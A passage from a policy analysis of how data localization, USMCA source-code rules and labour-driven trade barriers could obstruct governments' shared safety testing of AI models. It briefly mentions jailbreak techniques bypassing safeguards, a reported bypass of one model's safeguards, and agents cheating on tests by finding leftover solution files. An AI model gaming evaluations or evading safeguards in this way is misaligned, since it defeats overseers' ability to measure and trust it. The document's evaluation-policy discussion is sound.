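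India is an exception. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American foreign-policy think tank, one of the Indian government's four aims for its proposed localization rules was to increase economic growth and employment. The law India passed in 2023 has no general localization rule. Aaronson explains that it lets companies send personal data to any country not on the government's restricted list. The FCC's proposal on American call centres is another exception, since it mentions lost jobs and would keep customers' passwords inside the United States.

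Nobody seems to have counted how often governments mention jobs. A count would probably understate how often jobs are the motive, since trade law gives governments a reason to cite privacy or security instead. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a government may cite cybersecurity when its real purpose is protectionist industrial policy.

*Data Sovereignty* (Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth, 2026), which studied more than 150 countries from 2005 to 2024, found that data restrictions do not follow the usual pattern of protection for goods. Countries that compete well in digitally delivered services adopt fewer strict localization measures, especially where voters can hold politicians to account. Those countries have the most to lose if others copy their restrictions. In *Data Nationalism*, Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê warned that localization threatened the outsourcing of services to cities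 such as Bangalore, Accra and Manila.

AI could weaken the restraint that service exports place on data localization. If American companies replace their Manila call centres with software, the Philippines will have fewer service exports to protect and less reason to oppose localization. AI displacement could then lead to more localization even if no displaced worker asked for it. Balcázar and colleagues did not test this prediction, which is a guess based on the pattern they found.

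Localization would do little for displaced workers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tracked data-centre openings in 158 countries before and after they adopted transfer laws at least as strict as the GDPR. They found no response in most countries, but about a third more data centres opened in those whose industries sell mainly to consumers. A data centre employs few people once it is built, however, and those jobs are unlikely to go to displaced accounts clerks.

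### What each type does to AI safety work

No study seems to have measured how localization affects AI safety testing, so the effects in this table are inferences from what the laws cover and what the testing requires.

| Law | Test questions | Incident logs | Tests in local languages | Evaluation on a foreign cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at home | Can move | Can move once the company has stored a copy | Hardly affected | Allowed |
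| Transfer on conditions | Can usually move | Can move after legal work or official approval | Real conversations need the same approval | Allowed for approved data |
| Processing only at home | Can usually move | Foreign experts may have to work on domestic servers | Real conversations can be used only on a model that runs in the country | Ruled out for data the law covers |
| Transfer banned | Can usually move | Only findings can leave | Real conversations can be used only on a model that runs in the country | Ruled out for data the law covers |

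Test questions can usually cross borders because most contain no personal information, but those built from real patients' records may be restricted. China's rules on "important data" are another obstacle. The category includes anything that could endanger national security or public health, which could cover a question about making a virus more infectious. The OECD's *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross‑Border Flow of Non‑Personal Data* found 124 measures on non-personal data and judged that more than half were likely to hinder trade. Even so, governments' own secrecy about dangerous questions is probably a greater obstacle than localization.

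Localization affects incident logs most, because they contain people's own words. Suppose a man in Almaty describes his symptoms to a hospital's chatbot, which fails to recognise a stroke. The developer in California needs the conversation to find the fault, and a regulator in London wants to know whether British patients face the same danger. If Kazakhstan only required the hospital to keep a copy in the country, the hospital could send the log to both. If it allowed transfers on conditions, the hospital would need a lawful basis for each one, such as a contract with the recipient. Under a ban on transfers, neither could receive the log.

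Official approval can also take a long time. A company that needs a Chinese security assessment first assesses the risks itself, then applies to the provincial regulator and then to the national one, which has 45 days to decide. For a developer that releases three versions a year, those 45 days alone are more than a third of the time between releases. The developer cannot avoid the assessment by leaving the data in China and viewing it from abroad, because China counts that as a transfer.

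A transfer ban also limits which chatbot the hospital in Almaty can use. A model that runs in California receives patients' words there, so the hospital would need one that runs in Kazakhstan. The developer might then be unable to see how people use its model, which would make both mistakes and misuse harder to detect. A criminal group could split a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests from five countries, and if each country's records stayed at home, nobody would see the whole attack. Del Giovane and colleagues report a similar problem in computer security, where localization makes it harder for companies to share the "threat data" that identifies attacks. Their evidence comes partly from cloud providers, which also have commercial reasons to oppose localization.

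Tests in local languages matter because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Kazakh. Local testers can write their own questions and send them to a foreign model without exporting personal data, but invented questions miss some of the slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages of real users. Sending real conversations to a model in California counts as a transfer, so unless Kazakhstan exempted its own officials, the ban on such transfers could stop them from testing a foreign model on the way Kazakhs write. They could still use real conversations to test models that they can download and run in Kazakhstan, so strict localization makes those models easier to test than ones that only the developer can run.

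The Policy Center for the New South predicts that divergent data rules could produce national AI models with conflicting outputs. If that happened, evaluators would learn little about the safety of one country's model by testing another's. The prediction is speculative, because much of the text that developers train on comes from the open web, which most localization laws do not restrict.

Evaluations can also need a lot of computing power. An AI institute that tests how well a model carries out cyberattacks may run thousands of simulated attempts, and a small country may not have enough specialised chips for this. The institute could rent chips abroad, but not for data that it must process at home. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's findings suggest that in most countries a strict localization law will not lead anyone to build the missing capacity. In a questionnaire cited by Del Giovane and colleagues,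 companies estimated that localization raises the cost of managing data by 15 to 55 per cent, depending on the type of rule.

### Testing without moving the data

A government can inspect records without requiring companies to store them in the country. From 2006 to 2015 Denmark required companies to store their accounts there, with some exceptions. It now lets them store the accounts anywhere, as long as Danish authorities can see them. Brazil's central bank lets banks use foreign cloud services if it has an agreement to exchange information with the supervisors in the other country. An AI law could treat incident logs in the same way. But the regulator would then depend on the foreign government's cooperation, which could end in a trade dispute.

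If a country will not let data leave, foreign testers can have their tests run inside the country. The London regulator could send its questions and scoring program to Almaty, where local staff would run them on the hospital's records and send back the scores. This requires running a copy of the model in Kazakhstan, which a developer worried about theft may refuse to allow. The London regulator would also have to trust the local staff to keep its questions secret and follow its instructions. Because it would receive only the scores, it would not see strange answers that its scoring program had failed to recognise.

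Regulators could also share only results. Suppose a chatbot makes a certain fatal mistake once in 10,000 conversations, and ten countries each hold logs of 5,000. Each country has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no case (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Across all 50,000 conversations, the chance of seeing none is less than 1 per cent. If every country looks for the mistake and reports its count, regulators can add up the counts without moving any conversations, but they have to know what to count. A single case in one country's logs may look like a fluke, and only someone who can read all the logs would notice that it resembles three others.

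Engineers could use invented examples to share much of the information lost to data localization. If engineers in Almaty work out that a medical chatbot misses strokes when patients mix Kazakh and Russian, they can write a fictional conversation that triggers the same mistake. Anyone with access to the model can then reproduce it. This works less well for harm that develops slowly, such as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions over several weeks.

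### What the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement forbids

By 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries forbade data localization laws, though each agreement had its own exceptions, according to Del Giovane and colleagues. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, has some of the strictest rules. According to the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), it bars members from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities on their territory as a condition of doing business there. Members may restrict business transfers of data only where necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, and not as disguised protection.

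The digital chapter protects companies' data more than governments'. It does not apply to government procurement, or to most measures on information that a government holds or has others process on its behalf. A developer could rely on the chapter to move incident logs from Toronto to California. But Canada would probably not breach the chapter by forbidding its own AI institute to send test data to CAISI, the institute's American counterpart.

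Article 19.16 of the USMCA covers source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. A member country may not demand access to, or transfer of, the source code of software owned by a company or person from another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code". The agreement defines an algorithm broadly, as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

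Under an exemption, regulators and courts may require a company to preserve its code and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". They must guard against unauthorised disclosure, and the code remains a trade secret.

Companies want such clauses because they fear having to hand their technology to competitors, a fear they also had in the dispute over WAPI, China's wireless standard. Ferracane and colleagues found that 51 countries require companies to disclose source code in some circumstances, and that 40 of them make no commitment to keep it secret. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), business associations argued that forced disclosure also makes malicious cyberactivity easier.

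### Whether source-code clauses hinder AI audits

Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that Article 19.16 limits regulators too much. The American consumer group reads the exemption as allowing access only after a specific investigation has begun, when people may already have been harmed. It adds that officials may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code, and that the clause limits audits by independent outsiders. An essay on the digital-policy site Bot Populi argues that any ban on disclosure requirements threatens AI accountability.

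The exemption is wider than Public Citizen suggests. It covers inspections and examinations as well as investigations, and neither an inspection nor an examination implies that anyone has been harmed. A regulator could argue that checking one named product before it goes on sale is a specific examination. A law requiring every software company to deposit its code in a government archive would be much harder to defend.

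Public Citizen has a stronger point about independent auditors, because the exemption covers only regulators and courts. A law requiring companies to show their code to a private auditor before selling a product would probably breach the article. Some audits do not need the code, though. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, the auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups.

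Source code also matters less for large AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can read the code of a conventional hiring tool and find the line that deducts points for a gap in employment. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can find a rule by reading them in the same way. Most safety evaluations give the running model questions or tasks, which Article 19.16 does not restrict. Under the EU AI Act, authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

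A regulator might still want the weights themselves, for example to remove a model's safeguards and test what it could do without them. Lawyers could argue either way about whether weights are source code or an algorithm expressed in it. Disclosing weights is more dangerous than disclosing most code, because a thief who copies them has nearly the whole product.

### The American reversal of October 2023

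For years the United States was a leading advocate of rules like those in USMCA. On 25 October 2023, at a session in Geneva, it withdrew support for its own proposals on data flows, localization and source code in WTO talks on electronic commerce. About 90 WTO members were taking part, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Earlier that month the United States had paused similar proposals in trade talks with Asian and Pacific countries.

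The Biden administration called its trade policy "worker-centered", but its explanation for withdrawing support for the WTO e-commerce proposals was not about jobs. According to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. to end support for WTO e-commerce proposals* (2023), a spokesman for the US Trade Representative said that many countries were re-examining their approaches to data and source code. The administration wanted to leave them "policy space" to do so.

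Campaigners made the arguments about jobs and AI more directly. Public Citizen said that rules on the free flow of data enabled "the offshoring of data-related jobs". The Bot Populi essay, which criticises the same WTO talks, warned that limits on data rules and source-code disclosure would make it harder for governments to regulate AI, and listed unemployment among the problems governments needed to address.

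Critics of the withdrawal also claimed to speak for workers. John Murphy of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted that the effect on American companies and their workers would be "swift and painful" (Murphy (2023)). Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, attacked the decision. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Congress had approved the old objectives when it passed USMCA, by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. An essay republished by the Cross-Border Data Forum complained that the United States had abandoned the principle that distinguished its approach from China's, that data should flow freely unless there is a reason to restrict it.

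The United States' decision to stop asking other countries to give up their digital trade barriers is the closest real case of a labour-minded trade policy changing digital rules, but it only partly shows how job losses could lead to divided safety standards. Jobs were one concern among several, including privacy and the power of large technology companies, and AI had not yet had much visible effect on office employment. The United States also created no barrier of its own, and its existing commitments under USMCA stayed in force.

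The reversal could help some kinds of safety work and harm others. Without an international clause on source code, governments are freer to inspect software, but without one on data flows, they are also freer to stop incident logs from leaving the country. The agreement on electronic commerce that a smaller group of WTO members later completed contains no binding rules on any of the three subjects.

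The American position in 2026 is less clear. The Trump administration does not seem to have revived the WTO proposals, although it has sought freer data flows in deals with individual countries. In July 2025, for example, Indonesia promised to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. But Washington restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and other rivals.

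USMCA came up for review in 2026. American software companies want to keep its digital chapter, which BSA's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* calls a cornerstone of economic and national security strategy. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) also defends the chapter but criticises its exemption for government procurement. According to the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, Canada has floated a plan to keep government data in a "sovereign cloud" that would fall under that exemption. By July 2026 ICPA had found no published American proposal for the digital chapter as a whole.

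ICPA lists a side letter on AI source code and model weights among the possible changes to USMCA. Before any legislature has voted on the question, trade negotiators could therefore decide whether a North American safety regulator can demand a model's weights.

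## What shared testing of AI models needs and how trade barriers would block it

A regulator that has a model's weights can test the model from scratch. Using a safety evaluation that another country has already run would usually be quicker and cheaper, but officials would need to know much more about it than the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document that the network of AI institutes, NAAIMES, completed in Seoul, sets out much of what they would need. The network wrote it for third-party evaluators, meaning companies and laboratories that test models they did not build, but most of it applies equally to governments that want to use each other's results.

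### What has to match

Both countries have to test the same model, which is hard to ensure because developers update models without changing their names. Companies that host models for customers may also store the weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation) or limit how much text the model can take in at once. NAAIMES warns that two hosts can offer the same model with materially different abilities, so testers should record the host as well as the version.

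Testers also need comparable access to a model. Those who use the ordinary product measure what the model does with its safeguards on. If the developer gives them a copy without safeguards, they measure what a criminal could get out of the model after bypassing them. A regulator might want either result, but the two can differ because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping.

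Many tests now involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent's score depends on which tools the testers supply and how long they let it work. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Other settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, and one called temperature controls how random its answers are.

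Testers have to use the same questions, or at least questions that measure the same ability. A model that has been trained on the questions will score too high, so testers keep some of them private. Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting their instructions until the model does well on the questions they report. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, tuning the instructions on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and reporting the score on another 20 to 30 per cent.

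Two institutes can also score the same answers differently. For instance, one may pass a model that succeeds in any of several attempts, while the other requires success in a majority. Testers often use a second AI model to score long answers, and NAAIMES advises them to check a sample of its scores against human ones.

Finally, each side has to trust the other with secrets. Developers do not want competitors to learn about unreleased models, and institutes do not want questions about biological weapons to spread. Localization laws may stop users' conversations from leaving a country. Canada's AI institute has argued for "selective disclosure", according to AISI, in which testers would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive questions and details of how they got past a model's safeguards. This protects the public, but a foreign regulator would have to trust the testers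 about what they withheld.

The network's guide covers only automatically scored tests, mostly those that measure ability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of how readily a model misbehaves, and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. It refers readers to other guidance on agents and does not cover how to interpret results. Governments have therefore agreed on how to run the simpler tests before agreeing on the ones that matter most for safety.

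### What the institutes' joint tests found

The institutes have tested models together since 2024, mainly to find out how well their methods agree. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, in the first exercise. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. The teams then shared their code, read each other's transcripts and found that they had set different token limits and extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. After corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2.

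On a reading test that includes questions with no answer, British testers measured a score of 73.3 for the model, Singaporean testers 77.5 and American testers 82.7. The scores differed because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake. A regulator might prefer the British figure for judging how the model performs for a casual user, and the American one for judging the most it can do.

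The American and British institutes also tested unreleased models from American companies. They ran parallel tests on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes as the first time they had shared such results. In December 2024 they did the same with OpenAI's o1. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reported that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in both cases and gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release. Neither institute had to repeat all of the other's work, so this is the closest they have come to relying on each other.

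A second network exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automatic marks looked similar across most languages, but native speakers who checked them found discrepancies, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. France also gave the British institute cybersecurity questions that France had written for its own use, and the institute ran about 130,000 attempts at them. That is a good sign, since an institute's private questions are among the hardest things to share. The network warned readers not to treat any of the results as a judgement that a model was safe to release.

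The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Its published list of participants includes nine of the network's ten members, all except the United States. In the tests on fraud and data leaks, two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time and were more lenient in most languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. A government that accepted a foreign score marked only by an AI judge would therefore be relying on verdicts that a person would have reversed roughly one time in four.

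*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests, run by Australia, Britain and the EU, in which two models had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. One model both succeeded and failed at least once on 57 per cent of the tasks, and the other on 49 per cent. For about half the tasks, whether a model can do them therefore depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference.

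The published accounts of this exercise conflict on how temperature affected the models. Seah and colleagues report that model E did worse at high temperatures and model F was less sensitive. In UK AISI's summary, F did worse and E was largely unaffected. Anyone repeating the test from the summary could adjust the wrong model.

Singapore and South Korea then ran the comparison most useful to a regulator. They gave agents routine office jobs, such as sending a new employee a predecessor's notes, and checked whether the agents leaked passwords or health information. Each institute ran the same jobs with the same models on its own testing system. The January 2026 results differed widely. The three models met every safety criterion in 57, 36 and 14 per cent of Singapore's runs, but only 35, 14 and 3 per cent of South Korea's, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks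 in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The institutes attributed the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software that connects a model to its tools.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports another round of tests with different jobs and models. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did the whole job correctly and leaked nothing.

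| Who wrote the jobs | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

Baek and colleagues' figures are more encouraging than their conclusion that results are hard to reproduce on separately built systems. In five of the six comparisons, the two institutes' results were within five percentage points of each other, and with about 60 runs each, chance alone would often produce a larger gap. The exception was model B on Singapore's jobs, where the institutes disagreed about how well it did the work rather than about leaks. It met every safety criterion in all of Singapore's runs and 98 per cent of South Korea's, so a regulator interested only in leaks would have reached the same view in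 either country.

They still shared a great deal to get this far, including the models, the AI judge, the marking criteria and the jobs. Two governments in a trade dispute would find this much sharing hard to arrange.

### How one model could pass in one country and fail in another

Suppose two countries both ban the sale of any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a standard set of 200 hacking tasks. Each country's institute tests the same model, which completes 24 tasks (12 per cent) in the first country and 48 (24 per cent) in the second.

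Some difference is normal, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. The standard error measures how large such differences tend to be. For the gap between the two results it is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 200) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is therefore about three standard errors. If both institutes were really measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 comparisons. Some difference in method is a much more likely explanation. With only 50 tasks each, the same percentages would be about 1.6 standard errors apart, and nobody could rule out luck.

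The formula assumes the tasks are independent. If one faulty server spoiled thirty tasks at once, that fault alone could produce the gap, and the two institutes would have to compare records to discover it. UK AISI reports that in the third joint exercise, agents ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The gap could also arise if the second institute allowed two attempts at each task. A model with a 12 per cent chance on every task would succeed at least once in two tries about 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88² ≈ 0.23).

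Whatever the cause, the first country clears the model and the second stops it, although their laws are identical. The second country's institute also cannot be confident that the model exceeds the 20 per cent limit, because a result of 48 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18 to 30 per cent. The country's law would have to state whether a model fails when its score is above 20 per cent or only when the institute is reasonably sure that the true rate is.

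If the two countries had agreed to accept each other's certificates, the developer could use the favourable one to sell in both. Relying on that certificate might be a mistake. When testers are looking for dangerous abilities, the higher score usually deserves more weight, because a model that completes 48 hacking tasks is evidently able to do them. But agents sometimes cheat, for example by finding solution files left in the test environment, and then the lower score may be more accurate. The institutes can determine which score is right only by reading the transcripts, as the three teams did in 2024.

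Without the transcripts, each government could defend its own test result in good faith. The developer's home country could call the second country's test a trade barrier, and the second country could call the home country's test lax.

### Where national interests already enter

When the US Commerce Department replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI in June 2025, it told the new body to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to evaluate rival countries' AI systems. A European official who receives a CAISI result on an American model knows that CAISI is also supposed to resist European rules it considers burdensome.

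In September 2025 CAISI compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with several American ones. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The finding may well be right, but his department promotes sales of American AI and chose which models to compare, so foreign governments have reason to check the finding before acting on it. Other institutes can do so because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models.

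The strongest recent example of blocked access came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone the next day. On 26 June the government let it release Mythos 5 again with restricted access, and both models were back on 1 July. Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, called the ban the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

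The government acted because it believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that the risk was no different from that of models already on sale. A second laboratory could have helped settle the disagreement, but the order shut out all non-American staff at the other institutes in the network. It also cut off allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos in their cybersecurity work.

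The ban lasted 19 days, so it can't have delayed many tests. It may have a longer effect on how much other governments are willing to rely on American cooperation. Technology-industry sources told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that the order had complicated relations with allies and that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the Trump administration had still not published its framework for testing advanced models, which left several questions unanswered, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

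Meanwhile, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic directly in November about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the civil-society groups behind the open letter to EU leaders want the Commission to run its own evaluations, impose fines and remove models from the market. The EU AI Office has some of the skills for this. It was one of the three bodies that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But the companies are American, and if the Commission withdrew one of their models based on its own test, it could expect the kind of tariff threat that followed its fine on Google.

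CAISI's comparisons are about security and competition, the June order was about a flaw in a model's safeguards, and the Commission was asking about incidents. These cases show that governments can interrupt shared testing very quickly, though so far they have done so for reasons other than jobs.

### What a barrier against job losses would add

A barrier meant to protect workers would probably last longer than the June ban. The reason for a security order disappears once the developer repairs the safeguard, but a developer cannot restore accounts clerks' jobs without making its model worse at accounts. The government would have no obvious date for lifting the barrier, and the workers it protected would object to its removal.

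The barrier could affect each of the conditions for shared testing in a different way.

| What has to match | Trade measure that could break it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A rule that foreign developers must sell a modified version, for example one that only drafts replies for a human agent |
| Access | A ban on sales that makes the developer leave the country, or an export control in retaliation |
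| Tools and computing power | A requirement to run tests on domestic servers |
| Questions | A compulsory national test that foreign institutes cannot inspect |
| Scoring | A marking method fixed in law, which officials cannot adjust to match a partner's |
| Transcripts and secrets | Data localization, or an order not to share findings with a trade rival |

The first row is the most specific to labour policy. Suppose the Philippines allowed foreign chatbots in call centres only if a person approved every reply. Developers would sell a version with different instructions and fewer tools. Philippine officials would not learn much about the version their companies used from a British evaluation of the ordinary one, which can issue refunds and change passwords by itself, and British officials would learn equally little from a Philippine test. The two versions could run on the same underlying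 model, so tests of that model might still be worth sharing, but tests of the whole system would not.

When a developer leaves a market, the local institute also loses incident reports from its own citizens, and the regulator may lose its legal power to demand documents because the company no longer sells anything there. People would still use the model through foreign accounts, but nobody would collect reports of what went wrong.

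Labour barriers could also give developers a reason to fear capability tests. At present, measuring how well a model does office work is fairly harmless. If a government used high scores to decide which products to keep out, developers would hesitate to give its testers early access and might be glad if a model did badly. Safety testing would suffer too, because the ability to run a long task without help makes a model both useful in an office and dangerous in a cyberattack. An institute cannot easily measure that danger while the developer is hiding the ability.

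Most of the measures that governments have proposed to protect jobs would not block shared testing. Neither the American call-centre bill nor a duty on foreign AI would stop AI institutes from testing a model or sending each other the results, and a legislator worried about call-centre workers has no particular reason to forbid either. Institutes can also test models whose sale or use their own country restricts, at least if anyone can download them. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models after several American agencies had banned them from official devices.

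Retaliation against a trade barrier seems more likely to damage shared testing than the barrier itself. Suppose France barred American chatbots from customer service to protect call-centre jobs. The United States could respond with tariffs on wine, but it could also forbid American developers to give the French institute early access to new models. The June order showed that the government has a legal means of doing this and that a company will comply within a day. Several of the strongest models come from American developers, so losing early access would badly hamper France's testers while doing the United States very little harm.

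Washington would have some reason to keep exchanging test results with France. French testers might find a flaw that the Americans had missed, and cutting France off would make the network's other members wonder whether they were next. But officials handling a trade dispute look for leverage and may not think much about evaluation science. The commerce secretary, who oversees both CAISI and export controls, could protect the exchange or use it as a bargaining chip.

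No government appears to have a legal duty to accept another's evaluation of an advanced AI model, and the joint exercises were research rather than approvals. Trade barriers raised in response to AI job losses would therefore mostly prevent governments from building a system for relying on each other's evaluations, rather than split an existing one. This loss would be hard to notice because no certificate would become invalid.

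### Recognising each other's tests

The most direct fix is mutual recognition. To accept each other's decisions on which models to allow, governments would need the same limits as well as the same tests. They could instead accept only each other's test results, as drug regulators do with trial data. In the hacking example, the second country could accept the result of 24 out of 200 under the stated settings and still ban the model under a stricter law.

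Before two institutes can rely on each other's tests, they need proof that they get the same results. Chemical laboratories check this by measuring samples of the same material and comparing results. The Singapore–Korea tests are an early version of this for AI. The improvement between January and June suggests that the approach can work, although the two rounds are hard to compare because they used different models and tasks. Two institutes could agree to rely on each other for a given kind of test once their results had matched on a shared set of tasks, and repeat the comparison every year or so.

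Shared testing would have to keep up with frequent model releases. Faveri and colleagues set out a roadmap in which governments build trust and verification systems in months 24 to 48 and connect them across borders in months 36 to 60. A developer that releases three versions a year would release about fifteen over those 60 months. Governments would have to recognise a testing laboratory and its methods, because agreements about individual models would be out of date before anyone signed them.

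An agreement among the network's members would also raise the question of whether China could join. Under GATS, governments that recognise each other's certificates must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join. They do not have to admit a country whose laboratories they cannot trust, but they would need a better reason than disliking a competitor. It would also be awkward to refuse China a comparison exercise that might show its laboratories are good.

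An agreement to recognize each other's AI tests might survive a trade dispute, as the aircraft agreement between Europe and the United States did, although both sides there had aircraft to sell. Kenya and Singapore have joined the AI network but have no large AI developer to protect, and they may want cheap, reliable foreign evaluations more than countries that do.

### A common format for risk information

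Governments could also agree on how to record results. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam et al., 2026), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, proposes an "AI nutrition label", a machine-readable file that would accompany a model across borders and record its bias, its energy use and the origins of its training data. For bias, the developer would have to report at least one measure for all users together and one that compares groups.

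Their model is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. American agencies began requiring it from their suppliers after a 2021 executive order, and its use spread without a treaty. Governments that buy AI could likewise require risk files from their suppliers.

As it stands, the proposal does not address shared safety testing, because none of its three subjects is the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Wasi and colleagues accept that a common file would not align legal limits, so a model could carry the same label everywhere and still be legal in only some places. They also warn that large companies can turn a technical format into a trade barrier by tying it to tools they own.

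The file would be more useful if it included the details NAAIMES already asks testers to record, such as the model version, the host, the token limit, the state of the safeguards and the marking method. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot might then have noticed before testing that their token limits differed. In the hacking example, the two countries could have seen at once that one allowed two attempts. But a file can contain false information, and a government that distrusted the tester would not believe the file.

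Governments could adopt this repair without giving up a barrier or accepting a foreign verdict, so a minister under pressure over jobs could agree to it without seeming to favour foreign companies.

### Non-binding trade clauses

Countries could put promises of cooperation into trade agreements, even where they will not accept enforceable duties. Evidence that such promises have any effect comes from Sisto and van der Marel's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade. They studied 137 trade agreements containing 537 provisions that bear on AI, 60 per cent of them binding. Non-binding provisions were associated with about 12 per cent more trade in the industries that use AI most, and binding ones with about 13 per cent more.

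The difference is small, which suggests that governments lose little by choosing non-binding clauses. These did particularly well on data flows and on newer subjects such as standards and the compatibility of digital systems. Sisto and van der Marel recommend using them now, while governments still disagree, and adding binding rules later.

The study counts many kinds of clause as "AI provisions", though. Many are promises not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, or rules on privacy and trade secrets, and governments wrote them before the current generation of AI. The study's list of AI-intensive industries comes from a 2021 survey of European companies, which counted a firm as using AI if it used at least one of seven technologies, including text mining and speech recognition. So the 12 per cent describes trade in the products of industries that had adopted some AI. Nobody has measured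 how such clauses affect sales of advanced models.

Growth in trade also does not measure shared safety testing. A clause removing a duty on software would raise trade but give regulators no information about the software. Two countries could even increase trade by agreeing not to test each other's models, which would count as a success in this kind of study. The exchange of French hacking questions with the British institute was valuable for safety but did not increase exports.

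The institutes' network is itself non-binding. Its members have shared code, transcripts and private questions without a treaty requiring them to, but they also had no claim against the United States in June, when the export order kept their staff from accessing two of the world's most capable models.

A narrower clause might have helped. Governments could promise to exempt partner institutes' staff who are testing a model, and their test results, from any trade restrictions on AI, whether imposed for security or to protect jobs. This would not hurt displaced workers, because a few dozen government testers do not replace anyone in a call centre. Security officials would object more, since a model that is too dangerous to share with foreigners may also be too dangerous to share with some foreign testers. They could reasonably insist on vetting each tester, as governments already do when they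 share other secrets. A government could still break the promise, but it would have to do so openly, in front of partners whose test results it might soon want.

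## Other causes of divergence, and when divergence does no harm

The order that shut foreign testers out of two American AI models in June 2026 was a security measure unrelated to jobs. State rivalry, industrial policy and different ideas about regulation were dividing AI rules before AI displacement became visible, so job losses matter here only if they add to that division. The argument that job losses lead to separate tests may also overstate the harm, because some differences between countries are harmless or even useful. And people who fear for their jobs might demand common rules instead of barriers.

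### Rivalry between the United States and China

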